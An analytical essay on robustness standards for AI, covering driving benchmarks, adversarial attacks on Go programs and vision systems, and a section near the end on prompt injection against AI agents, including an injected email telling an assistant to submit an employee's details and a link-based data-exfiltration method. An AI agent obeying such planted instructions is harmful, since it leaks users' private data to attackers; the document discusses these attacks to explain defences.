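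*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the first model handles a cut-in, where a slower car moves over from the next lane. The modelled driver does not respond while the other car stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its own lane. Once the car goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², a hard emergency stop.

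Take a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and a slower one at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, that swings quickly into its path. They are closing at 10 metres per second. The gap that the modelled driver needs in order to avoid a crash has three parts:

- the reaction, 1.15 seconds at 10 metres per second: 11.5 metres
- the 0.6 seconds in which the braking builds up: 10 × 0.6 − (7.6 × 0.6²)/6, or about 5.5 metres
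- full braking from the remaining closing speed of 7.72 metres per second: 7.72²/(2 × 7.6), or about 3.9 metres

The total is about 21 metres. If the other car is further ahead than that when it starts to move over, the crash counts as preventable. If it is only 15 metres ahead, the modelled driver hits it at a closing speed of about 33 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

A machine may be able to do better than the modelled driver. With the same brakes but a reaction time of half a second, it would need only 14.5 metres and would just avoid the car 15 metres ahead. If judged only against the modelled driver, a system that had this ability and failed to use it would still pass. However, Regulation 157 also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. This requirement goes beyond the human benchmark, but an inspector can't use the modelled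 driver to check it.

The second model is meant to represent a more defensive driver. It estimates risk on a sliding scale and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Such a driver might slow down before the other car has clearly begun to change lanes.

### Testing the reference drivers against real ones

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, a slower car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar. They then replaced the volunteer's braking with a constant speed and had each model take control of the car in simulation.

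The first model generally braked later than the volunteers did, and it crashed in three cases that they had survived. The second braked much earlier than they did, possibly because it reacted too strongly to small sideways movements. The researchers concluded that the first model doesn't behave like a competent and careful driver and that the second is overly careful.

Only three of the 685 events of this general kind in the project's database were crashes, so although a set of near-crashes leaves out the drivers who failed, which could favour people in the comparison, there were few such drivers. The first model crashed in three of the 38 cases. Those cases may have been more dangerous than the rest, because the selection dropped mild ones, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The selection also left out drivers whom the project had recorded as distracted and those who had steered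 away instead of braking. Even so, the drivers were volunteers whom nobody had picked for their skill, and a model of a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well.

The choice of model changes what the law requires, even though both standards have the same name. A manufacturer that uses the first model can excuse some crashes that ordinary attentive drivers avoid, while one that uses the second is held to a standard that most attentive drivers would not meet.

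### A driver described by behaviour

Britain's draft principles take the other approach and describe what a careful and competent driver does. The Department for Transport found that people naturally think of good driving this way. Participants in six public workshops talked about anticipating hazards and adjusting speed to the conditions, and hardly mentioned crash rates. The department grouped their answers into five themes: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to the road and weather. It turned these into principles and added others, such as one requiring a vehicle to stay within the limits it was designed for.

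Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners already use to judge human drivers to assess automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to be admitted to the national training programme for driving examiners.

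An inspector can check a vehicle against a list of behaviours on a track or in a simulator before it carries passengers, without waiting for millions of miles of crash data. After a crash, an investigator can use the same list to judge whether the vehicle responded to the hazard as a good driver would have.

The weak point in the department's reasoning is the assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is a fair assumption for people. A learner who spots a cyclist during a driving test will almost certainly recognise one in a different coat the next day, so the examiner needs only a small sample. Neural networks don't always generalise in that way, as the photograph of bananas labelled as a crocodile showed. A vehicle could behave perfectly throughout its test and still be unable to recognise something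 that any human candidate would.

### Waymo's comparison with people

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, makes both kinds of comparison with human drivers. One comparison uses Waymo's own reference driver, a model of a person who is always attentive. The Department for Transport describes an operator's "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired, and says this driver may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions.

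The other comparison uses crash records. According to research that the department cites, Waymo's vehicles had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel by January 2025, with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data that Waymo supplied, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers overall.

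The department treats these figures as evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average driver, which would satisfy the third of the Law Commissions' standards. The figures don't show how the vehicles compare with a careful and competent driver. Suppose that over a certain distance average drivers have 100 serious crashes and Waymo's vehicles have 15. If careful and competent drivers had 40, Waymo would have about 63% fewer than they do. If they had only 10, Waymo would have 50% more. An 85% reduction therefore meets the legal standard only if careful and competent drivers have at most 85% fewer serious crashes than average drivers.

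That share is hard to estimate. The department reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020, but careful people also make errors, so the figure for careful driving must be lower by an unknown amount. The American results would also need adjusting before being used in Britain. The draft principles require human data to come from comparable places and to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

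### What the benchmark keeps of human perception

The legal standard is based on a careful driver who is sober, rested and attentive, which makes it considerably stricter than one based on the average driver. This driver still has ordinary human perception, and so needs time to react, has trouble in fog and glare, and can't see behind a parked van. A vehicle that is no better at any of these things can still meet the standard.

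One clause of Regulation 157 uses human perception directly as its test. If a competent and careful driver could be expected to notice a collision, the system has to respond as traffic law requires, for instance by stopping. The clause doesn't apply to a bump too slight for such a driver to notice, even if the car's sensors record it.

The reference drivers, by contrast, include almost no perception. The first model works from the exact positions and speeds of the two cars, which the simulation supplies, and represents perception only as a delay of 0.4 seconds. It never overlooks a grey car in heavy rain or mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, so it can't be used to estimate how often a person would. It is a benchmark only for when to brake once the driver knows what is there.

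To set a benchmark based on human vision, a regulator would need experiments like those of Hu and colleagues on frost and blur. Under the draft British principles, vehicles should detect hazards and adapt to the weather, but the principles set no thresholds based on human vision.

### Deliberate deception

None of the ten draft British principles mentions people who deliberately try to fool a vehicle. The department considered a principle on cyber resilience but left it out, saying that other parts of the regulatory system deal with security better. Some respondents in 2025 had complained that the government was treating security as something to check afterwards instead of designing it in from the start. Regulation 157 has a section on cyber security, and Inside Global Tech lists cybersecurity among the requirements of the new UN rules. But someone who alters a road sign doesn't touch the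 vehicle's software, so they might not count as a cyber attacker.

The human benchmark implicitly covers some of these attacks. For example, stickers on a stop sign might make a vehicle's camera read it as a speed limit, while any driver could still recognize the stop sign. A careful and competent driver would stop, so a vehicle that drove on would fall below the standard and also break the principle on obeying road signs. The same reasoning applies if someone makes a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there, since an attentive driver would have seen an empty road.

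The weakness could go unnoticed before approval. The reference drivers in Regulation 157 cover three ordinary traffic situations: a car cutting in, a car moving aside to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead braking suddenly. An examiner with a list of behaviours sees only how the vehicle handles the unaltered signs on the test route. Crash records include deception only if somebody attempted it during the recorded miles, so a fleet could have an excellent record and still be easy to fool.

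The human-driver benchmark gives no protection against tricks that also fool people. If a prankster replaces a 30 mph sign with a convincing 60 mph one, a careful driver who doesn't know the road may well speed up. A vehicle that does the same meets the benchmark, even if its stored map has the correct limit.

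## The view that AI should be harder to fool than people

Some people think a human-level standard is too low because an attacker can do things to a machine that nobody can do to a person.

### Private practice, retries and identical copies

An attacker can often buy or download a copy of a piece of software and practise tricking it at home, where nobody sees the failures. To trick a security guard, the attacker has to practise on the actual guard, who may remember them.

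Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whether the target is the guard or the software. If p is the chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the guard grows suspicious after three attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the attacker can try the software 500 times, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The software is as hard to fool as the guard on any single attempt, yet the attacker almost always gets through. To keep the chance over 500 attempts down to 3%, the software would have to fail only about once in 16,600 attempts, which would make it about 166 times harder to fool than the guard.

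The calculation assumes that each attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on whether earlier attempts failed, but in practice it often does. If the 500 attempts are five tricks with a hundred trivial variations each, and all variations of a trick work or fail together, the chance that at least one attempt works drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests. A company can also imitate the suspicious guard by locking an account after three failed attempts, though this doesn't stop attackers from practicing on a private copy.

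The problem is worse when many AI systems are identical copies. If a trick has an independent 1% chance of fooling each of 10,000 drivers, it will fool about 100 of them. A trick used on 10,000 cars running the same software under the same conditions will fool either all of them or none. If it has a 1% chance of working, the average is still 100, but an attacker with a private copy of the software can find out in advance which tricks work and use only those.

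The attacker can also wait until the developer has chosen a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. When a developer trains a detector to catch its attacks, the benchmark searches for new ones that the detector misses.

### The attack on superhuman Go programs

Machines may not become hard to fool as they become more capable. The best evidence for this comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. It searches ahead before each move, and more search generally makes it stronger.

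Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run a copy of KataGo on any position and use its response, but had no access to its network's internal values. It began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions as it improved. KataGo did not learn from these games.

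The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they repeated the attack process on the patched program and found a more serious weakness.

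The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best people, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

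The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins only by exploiting a blind spot that other Go programs share. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and then used the trick himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

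### Three defences and their results

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and tried two further defences. They first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. They also tried replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

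| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
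| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table gives results against attackers trained to beat each version. The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo beat every earlier attacker nearly every time, provided it had enough search. But new attackers kept finding variations on the ring. Apart from those used on the vision transformer, they needed between 5% and 26% as much computing as their targets. One attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and later loses much more. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, though it did worse against deeper search.

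Tseng and colleagues also propose a definition of human-level robustness for such programs. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs met this definition. Amateurs can beat the ring attack practically every time by capturing the attacker's weak group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

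Later work has reduced the weakness but has not shown that it is gone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, this cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. The recorded attacks could not adapt to the new network, however, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that fixed attacks are easy to defend against. KataGo's main training run moved to transformer networks in August and September 2026, according to its update log, but the log includes no test of them against the ring attack.

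Similar brittleness appears in games other than Go. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), researchers trained an attacker to remove some of the moves available to self-taught programs in small poker variants and other games. The attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This is weaker evidence for a comparison with people, who would also play worse without their best moves.

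Tseng and colleagues point out that it should be easy to build a robust system for Go. The programs are much better than people, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and every practice game has an opponent trying to win. If strong average performance doesn't make Go programs robust, developers can't expect it to make self-driving cars robust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

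The results show that these programs are less robust than people, but not that human robustness is too low a standard. The attacks were also designed for machines. Nobody has trained a program on millions of games against one human player, so it is unknown how a person would fare against such an attack.

### Security amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that AI should be harder to fool than people because human judgement is flawed. A clever but misleading argument, or some other input, can make even a careful person behave badly. If developers train a system to imitate people or win their approval, it is likely to inherit these flaws, and a standard of matching people would preserve them.

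In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes bad luck from attack. If each member of a team has a tiny chance of sabotaging the work on a given day, a large team is safe, because two members are very unlikely to do so on the same day. But if an argument persuades one person to sabotage the work, ten copies of that person who hear it will all do the same. Adding copies helps only when their failures are independent. Christiano uses the term security amplification for the task of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

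He proposes that the group split each question into simpler ones, then split those again, so that no member sees a whole dangerous input. If every piece is simpler than the simplest question that could corrupt one member, every piece is safe, and a successful attack on the group has to be more complex than one on an individual. Groups can then serve as the members of larger groups, and each repetition should raise the complexity of the simplest successful attack, until no attacker could find one.

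This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano tentatively uses

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random, without hostile intent, would arrive at question Q. "When did this happen?" has low complexity because it comes up in answering many larger questions, such as whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. An attack has high complexity if people would almost never come across it by chance.

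A team could check part of the argument by brute force. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and the team could test whether any of the questions made a careful person behave badly. Christiano is fairly comfortable assuming that 10⁸ random questions would include none that did this, but very uncomfortable assuming the same of 10³⁰.

The rest is conjecture. Christiano doesn't think his definition of complexity is right, and he accepts that a group can behave badly even if every member behaves well, and that splitting up questions can't achieve security amplification by itself. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues that, in his wider programme, his answer to one objection tends to make another worse, and that no concrete version answers them all at once.

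The distinction between bad luck and attack is still valid even if the proposal fails. A developer who takes a majority vote among ten copies of a model gains some protection against random errors, but almost none against an input that fools the model every time.

### People can be studied and steered too

The argument that AI should be harder to fool than people relies on people being hard to study. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) by building an attacker for human choices, much as Wang and colleagues later did for KataGo. They couldn't train it on people directly, because people respond too slowly and the training needed too many rounds. Instead, they recorded people doing a task normally, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and trained the attacker against that network. Then they tried the attacker on new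 volunteers.

In one task, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they earned a reward. Before each choice, the attacker set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, but its goal was to get people to pick one square as often as possible. The 157 volunteers picked that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The attacker achieved this mainly by putting rewards on the other square when it predicted that the person wouldn't choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen.

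In another task, volunteers were asked to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The attacker could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about how anyone was responding. It placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people tended to make mistakes. Volunteers made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

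The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a volunteer received 20 units of money and could send some to the attacker. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the attacker decided how much to return. An attacker trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid random amounts. A version trained for fairness narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings, so the same method can also steer people towards outcomes that are good for them.

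These effects are much smaller than a 97% win rate, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The attacker shifted averages, and most volunteers could still have chosen differently on any given trial. But it did not need to practise on the people it faced. For the task with the squares, data from 484 other people were enough to build the model. People therefore have some of the weakness of identical copies, because an attacker can learn their shared habits from others. Web designers already exploit shared habits with dark patterns, interfaces that steer users into choices against their own aims.

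Models of human choice are also becoming more general. *Centaur* (2024) presents a foundation model of human cognition, and one of its data sets contains 160,200 choices by 534 people. With a good general model, an attacker might not need to collect new data on people for each task.

This reply weakens the claim that only machines face attackers who practise in private, but it doesn't support settling for human-level robustness. If a trained attacker can steer people, a machine that is only as hard to steer will be open to the same kind of attack, and the attacker can practise on it much more easily.

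### What extra robustness costs

Another reply is that making a system harder to fool can make it worse at its ordinary work. After nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it had started from, when both used the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength in exchange for robustness. They argue that the two do not fundamentally conflict in Go, which suggests that the training method caused the loss of strength. The conflict may be more fundamental in image recognition, as NIST's account of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy implies.

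A somewhat weaker Go program harms nobody, but the same loss of performance could matter a great deal elsewhere. A face-checking service might have a million honest users and 100 impostors. If making it more robust raises the share of honest users it wrongly rejects from 1% to 1.5%, it will reject 5,000 more of them and stop at most 100 impostors. The change is worthwhile only if a successful impostor does more than 50 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which may well be true for a bank but probably isn't for a gym.

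### Measuring "more than human"

A standard above human level also needs its own measure. The British government found that nobody had defined one for driving. For game-playing programs, the most developed candidate comes from Tseng and colleagues, who measure robustness by the minimum computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games.

On this measure, nine rounds of defence made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 search steps, the attack on the undefended program took about 2,200 days of work by one graphics processor and won 97% of games. The most successful known attack on the defended program took about 7,300 days and won 59% of games. These figures are upper limits on the computation an attacker needs, because someone may find an attack that needs less. The measure also depends on what the attacker can see, because anyone who obtains the program's internal numbers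 can play an exact copy of it and win half the games with no training.

The measure also can't show when a machine has passed human level, because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train an equally effective attacker against a person. Tseng and colleagues do compare programs with people, by testing whether an ordinary player could take over and do better, but their test sets a minimum and can't show how far above it a program is.

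The calculation about the guard suggests a simpler measure, the chance that an attacker with stated access succeeds at least once in a stated number of attempts. A regulator could require that this chance stay below 3% over 500 attempts, and testers could check it with whatever attacks they know. The number of attempts is hard to choose, because 500 is far too few for an attacker with a private copy of the system and probably too many for one who has to stand in front of an airport camera with a border guard watching.

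## The view that requirements should start from the attacker and the harm

Some security researchers set requirements by asking who might attack a system and what damage would follow. On this view, people matter only when they play a part in the attack, for instance as guards who might notice it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, after reviewing more than fifty papers on defending machine learning systems. In nearly all of those papers, the attacker receives a random input, such as a photograph, and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers face these restrictions. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

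| What the attacker may submit | Example | What people do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks faces | Nobody is watching |
| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam that advertises a product | The recipient has to understand the advert |
| Anything that looks innocent | A disguise worn past a camera and guards | The guards must not become suspicious |
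| An altered version of a given item, with its content intact | A pirated stream of a boxing match | Viewers gladly accept a cropped picture |
| A change that nobody can detect | None found | |

An attacker might prefer an undetectable change, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer. But if only a visible change works, they will use that. Of the people in the table, the attacker is trying to fool only the guards, while the boxing fans are on the attacker's side.

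### Why tiny changes are seldom the best attack

Papers on adversarial examples often warn that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. An impostor at a staffed checkpoint would choose a good prosthetic mask over patterned glasses that fool only the software, because the mask also fools the guard. A human benchmark would do little to prevent either attack, since a driver can also fail to stop when the sign is missing.

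Training a network to resist tiny changes may not protect it against crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits, which was then the best defended of its kind. When Gilmer's team altered only the background around each digit, the network resisted none of the attacks. The team also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image. Half the time, this caused an error within six tries, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the network.

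A defence can even make a system less safe if it causes more mistakes on ordinary images, because an attacker can then submit unaltered pictures until the system gets one wrong. Goodfellow, a co-author, thought the others put too much weight on this. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and developers should weigh errors on ordinary images against errors under attack by how often they expect an attack.

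Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary images from 2% to 4% and cuts the error rate under attack from 90% to 50%. If attackers supply a share q of all images, the defended system makes fewer mistakes overall when

0.04(1 − q) + 0.50q < 0.02(1 − q) + 0.90q,

which is true when q is above about 4.8%. For one real defence, the paper puts this break-even share at 7.1%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the invented example falls to about 0.5%. A developer therefore needs estimates of both the attacker and the harm to decide whether the defence is worth having, and human accuracy doesn't enter into it.

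### What has changed since 2018

Researchers now study a much wider range of attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It lists the real-world danger of each type of attack, such as a collision or a leak of private data. Of the 29 attacks on machine vision in its summary, 14 are physical, although a survey of robots and vehicles would naturally include many physical attacks.

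Some researchers also test complete products. *MobilBye* (2019) tested whether a simpler attack, rather than a complicated one, could manipulate a driver-assistance device that drivers can buy. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated the car's other safety mechanisms along with the attack. A misread image matters less if automatic braking still prevents the crash.

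*bAdvertisement* (2022) slightly weakens the case against undetectable changes. It describes an attacker who breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement, where driver-assistance software would read it but drivers wouldn't notice it. Secrecy is useful here because staff might stop the print run if they saw something odd. However, the advertisement doesn't have to match the original exactly, as long as it looks innocent.

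### Projected objects and reflected faces

A camera can mistake a picture of an object for the object itself. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) with two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. When they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla suddenly stopped. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. In an earlier version of the study, projected images also made a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

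Tests in which people label photographs don't reveal this error, because a person shown a picture of the projected sign will give the same answer as the car. The car recognised the picture correctly but wrongly treated it as a real sign on the road. Comparing the car with a careful driver works better, because a careful driver wouldn't brake for a stop sign in an advertisement.

Other projections might also deceive a careful driver, and the human benchmark doesn't cover those. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes false lane markings projected onto a test track and reports that they look authentic to both cameras and people. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses flat images drawn to look solid from one viewpoint, a technique street artists use to trick pedestrians, and finds that they fool many different object detectors.

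An engineer who starts from the harm would look for evidence that a projector can't fake. Nassi and colleagues built a detector that examines an object's surroundings, surface and reflected light. Given a real object and a projection, it would rate the real one as more genuine about 99% of the time. A car can also check its camera against radar, which measures distance directly and which human drivers don't have.

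Face recognition has a similar weakness. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) adapted Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which a hidden actor's reflection in a sheet of glass looks like a ghost on stage. They put a pane of glass at 45 degrees between a camera and a person's face and laid a tablet showing another person's face below it, so the camera recorded a blend of the two faces. They did this for 100 people and ran the recordings through five face-matching programs, set loosely enough to accept 5% of ordinary impostors.

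The programs accepted between 0.55% and 32.75% of the frames as somebody else, often someone other than the person on the tablet. ArcFace, the most vulnerable program, matched 6.7% of frames to that person and 25.3% to a third person who was in neither picture. An attacker who wants to pass as one particular employee would therefore succeed less often than the overall rate suggests, while one who needs to match anyone on a list would do better. A video also gives the attacker many chances, and 99 of the 100 recordings contained at least one frame that ArcFace wrongly accepted.

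The study also tested programs that check whether a camera is filming a live person. They passed as live about 80–96% of the frames with strong reflections. This is weak evidence about the reflections, because the "live" faces were photographs on a laptop screen. The programs passed 90–95% of these photographs even without a reflection, so they were already failing to detect the screen.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that the attacker would look fairly normal to an onlooker, or a little blurry, but they didn't test this. A guard would very likely notice somebody holding a pane of glass in front of their face. But how well a guard would do is irrelevant at an unattended entrance. The owner could add a depth sensor there, or require a second form of identification for the most important doors.

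### Text that people never see

A web page can contain text that people can't see because it is the same colour as the background or is in code that the browser doesn't display. An AI agent that reads the page's code may take in this text, including any instructions in it. Gilmer and colleagues mention an older equivalent, sounds that people can't understand but voice assistants obey.

Nobody can be fooled by words they never see, so everyone gets a perfect score on hidden text, regardless of their judgement. Experimenters could make the text visible and ask people to respond to it, but that would change the page being tested.

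Hu and colleagues' rule is that a change which doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the machine's either. This seems to imply that agents should ignore hidden text. But some text that most people don't see is useful, such as descriptions of pictures on web pages for blind users, and an agent may need it to do its job. A better rule would depend on who wrote the text and what it could cause the agent to do.

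### Treating an AI agent like an employee

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) takes this approach. It compares prompt injection with social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving away information or access. Companies know some employees will fall for such tricks, so they limit what any one employee can do. OpenAI wants developers to do the same for agents.

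Early prompt injections could be as simple as an order to AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article. OpenAI says models have become less vulnerable to such orders, and attackers now write more plausible messages. One from 2025 looked like an ordinary office email about a company restructuring. In between routine tasks, it said the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. Programs that scan for malicious text usually miss such messages, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

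OpenAI's main example is a customer service agent, human or AI, who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie about a missing refund or make threats. The agent's employer sets rules for the agent but expects some of these customers to succeed anyway, so it uses ordinary software, which customers can't persuade, to limit how much the agent can refund to each customer and to flag suspicious emails.

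Suppose 200 customers a day lie to the agent, it believes 10% of them, and it can refund each customer at most $50. The company loses at most $1,000 a day. If the liars improved until the agent believed them all, the company could lose up to $10,000 a day. The company can calculate this maximum without knowing how gullible the agent is, but it does need to know how many customers will lie, so it should also limit total refunds per day.

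For ChatGPT, OpenAI combines such limits with source–sink analysis, a method from software security. A source is any route by which an attacker can influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a stranger. An attacker needs both, so developers can make the system safer by guarding the path from source to sink.

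An attacker could steal data from an agent that can read a user's email and open web links. The attacker sends an email asking the agent to open a link with an employee's home address added to the end. When the agent opens the link, the attacker's server receives the address. The attack works only because the agent has access to both email and the web. Removing both would prevent the attack but leave the agent almost useless. OpenAI's compromise, Safe Url, tries to detect when a link would send out information the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks for permission.

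When an agent asks for permission, the final safeguard is its user, who can be tricked too. A user who has approved twenty harmless requests may approve a harmful one without reading it. How easily the user can be fooled therefore still matters in OpenAI's design.

OpenAI recommends that developers put the same controls on an agent that a human would have in its position. It also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though using such a model may be impractical or too expensive. The two positions are compatible. A bank limits what even its most sceptical cashier can pay out, because a rare mistake could be very costly. If models do become harder to fool than people, companies will still need limits, though less often.

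However, controls designed for people may be too loose for an agent. A clerk handles perhaps a few dozen customers a day, while an agent can handle thousands of conversations at once, so a refund limit that is sensible for a clerk could lead to ruinous losses when applied to an agent.

### Whether gullibility is the right comparison

Critics of the comparison can point out that a language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one long sequence of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but the basic design doesn't guarantee that it will. An employee who opens a letter saying "ignore your manager and send me the files" knows that the letter isn't from the manager. If a model obeys the same sentence on a web page, it has failed to separate instructions from information, which is different from being persuaded, and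 more scepticism about people's stories wouldn't fix it.

OpenAI's account of how attacks have changed suggests a reply. If bare commands work less and less often while plausible stories still work, the remaining problem does resemble human gullibility. But the post gives no figures for this trend, and OpenAI can describe only the attacks it knows about. The restructuring email fits both explanations, because it told a believable story but also addressed the assistant directly and claimed an authority that only the user could give.

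The limits on refunds and links work regardless of why the agent was deceived. The reason matters more for what developers try to improve. Nobody can redesign an employee's brain so that it never treats a stranger's letter as an order, but developers might find a way to make software keep its instructions separate from the text it reads. They did this with databases, where programmers can keep commands separate from whatever a customer types into a form. Thinking of agents as gullible staff could lead a company to accept failures that better engineering would prevent.

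### Security laws without a human reference

The EU's AI Act also sets security requirements without referring to human performance. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article names. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

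These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

Article 15 won't apply directly to cars even then. Motor vehicles have their own approval rules and are listed in one section of the AI Act's Annex I. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles cover products in that section, and Article 15 isn't among them.

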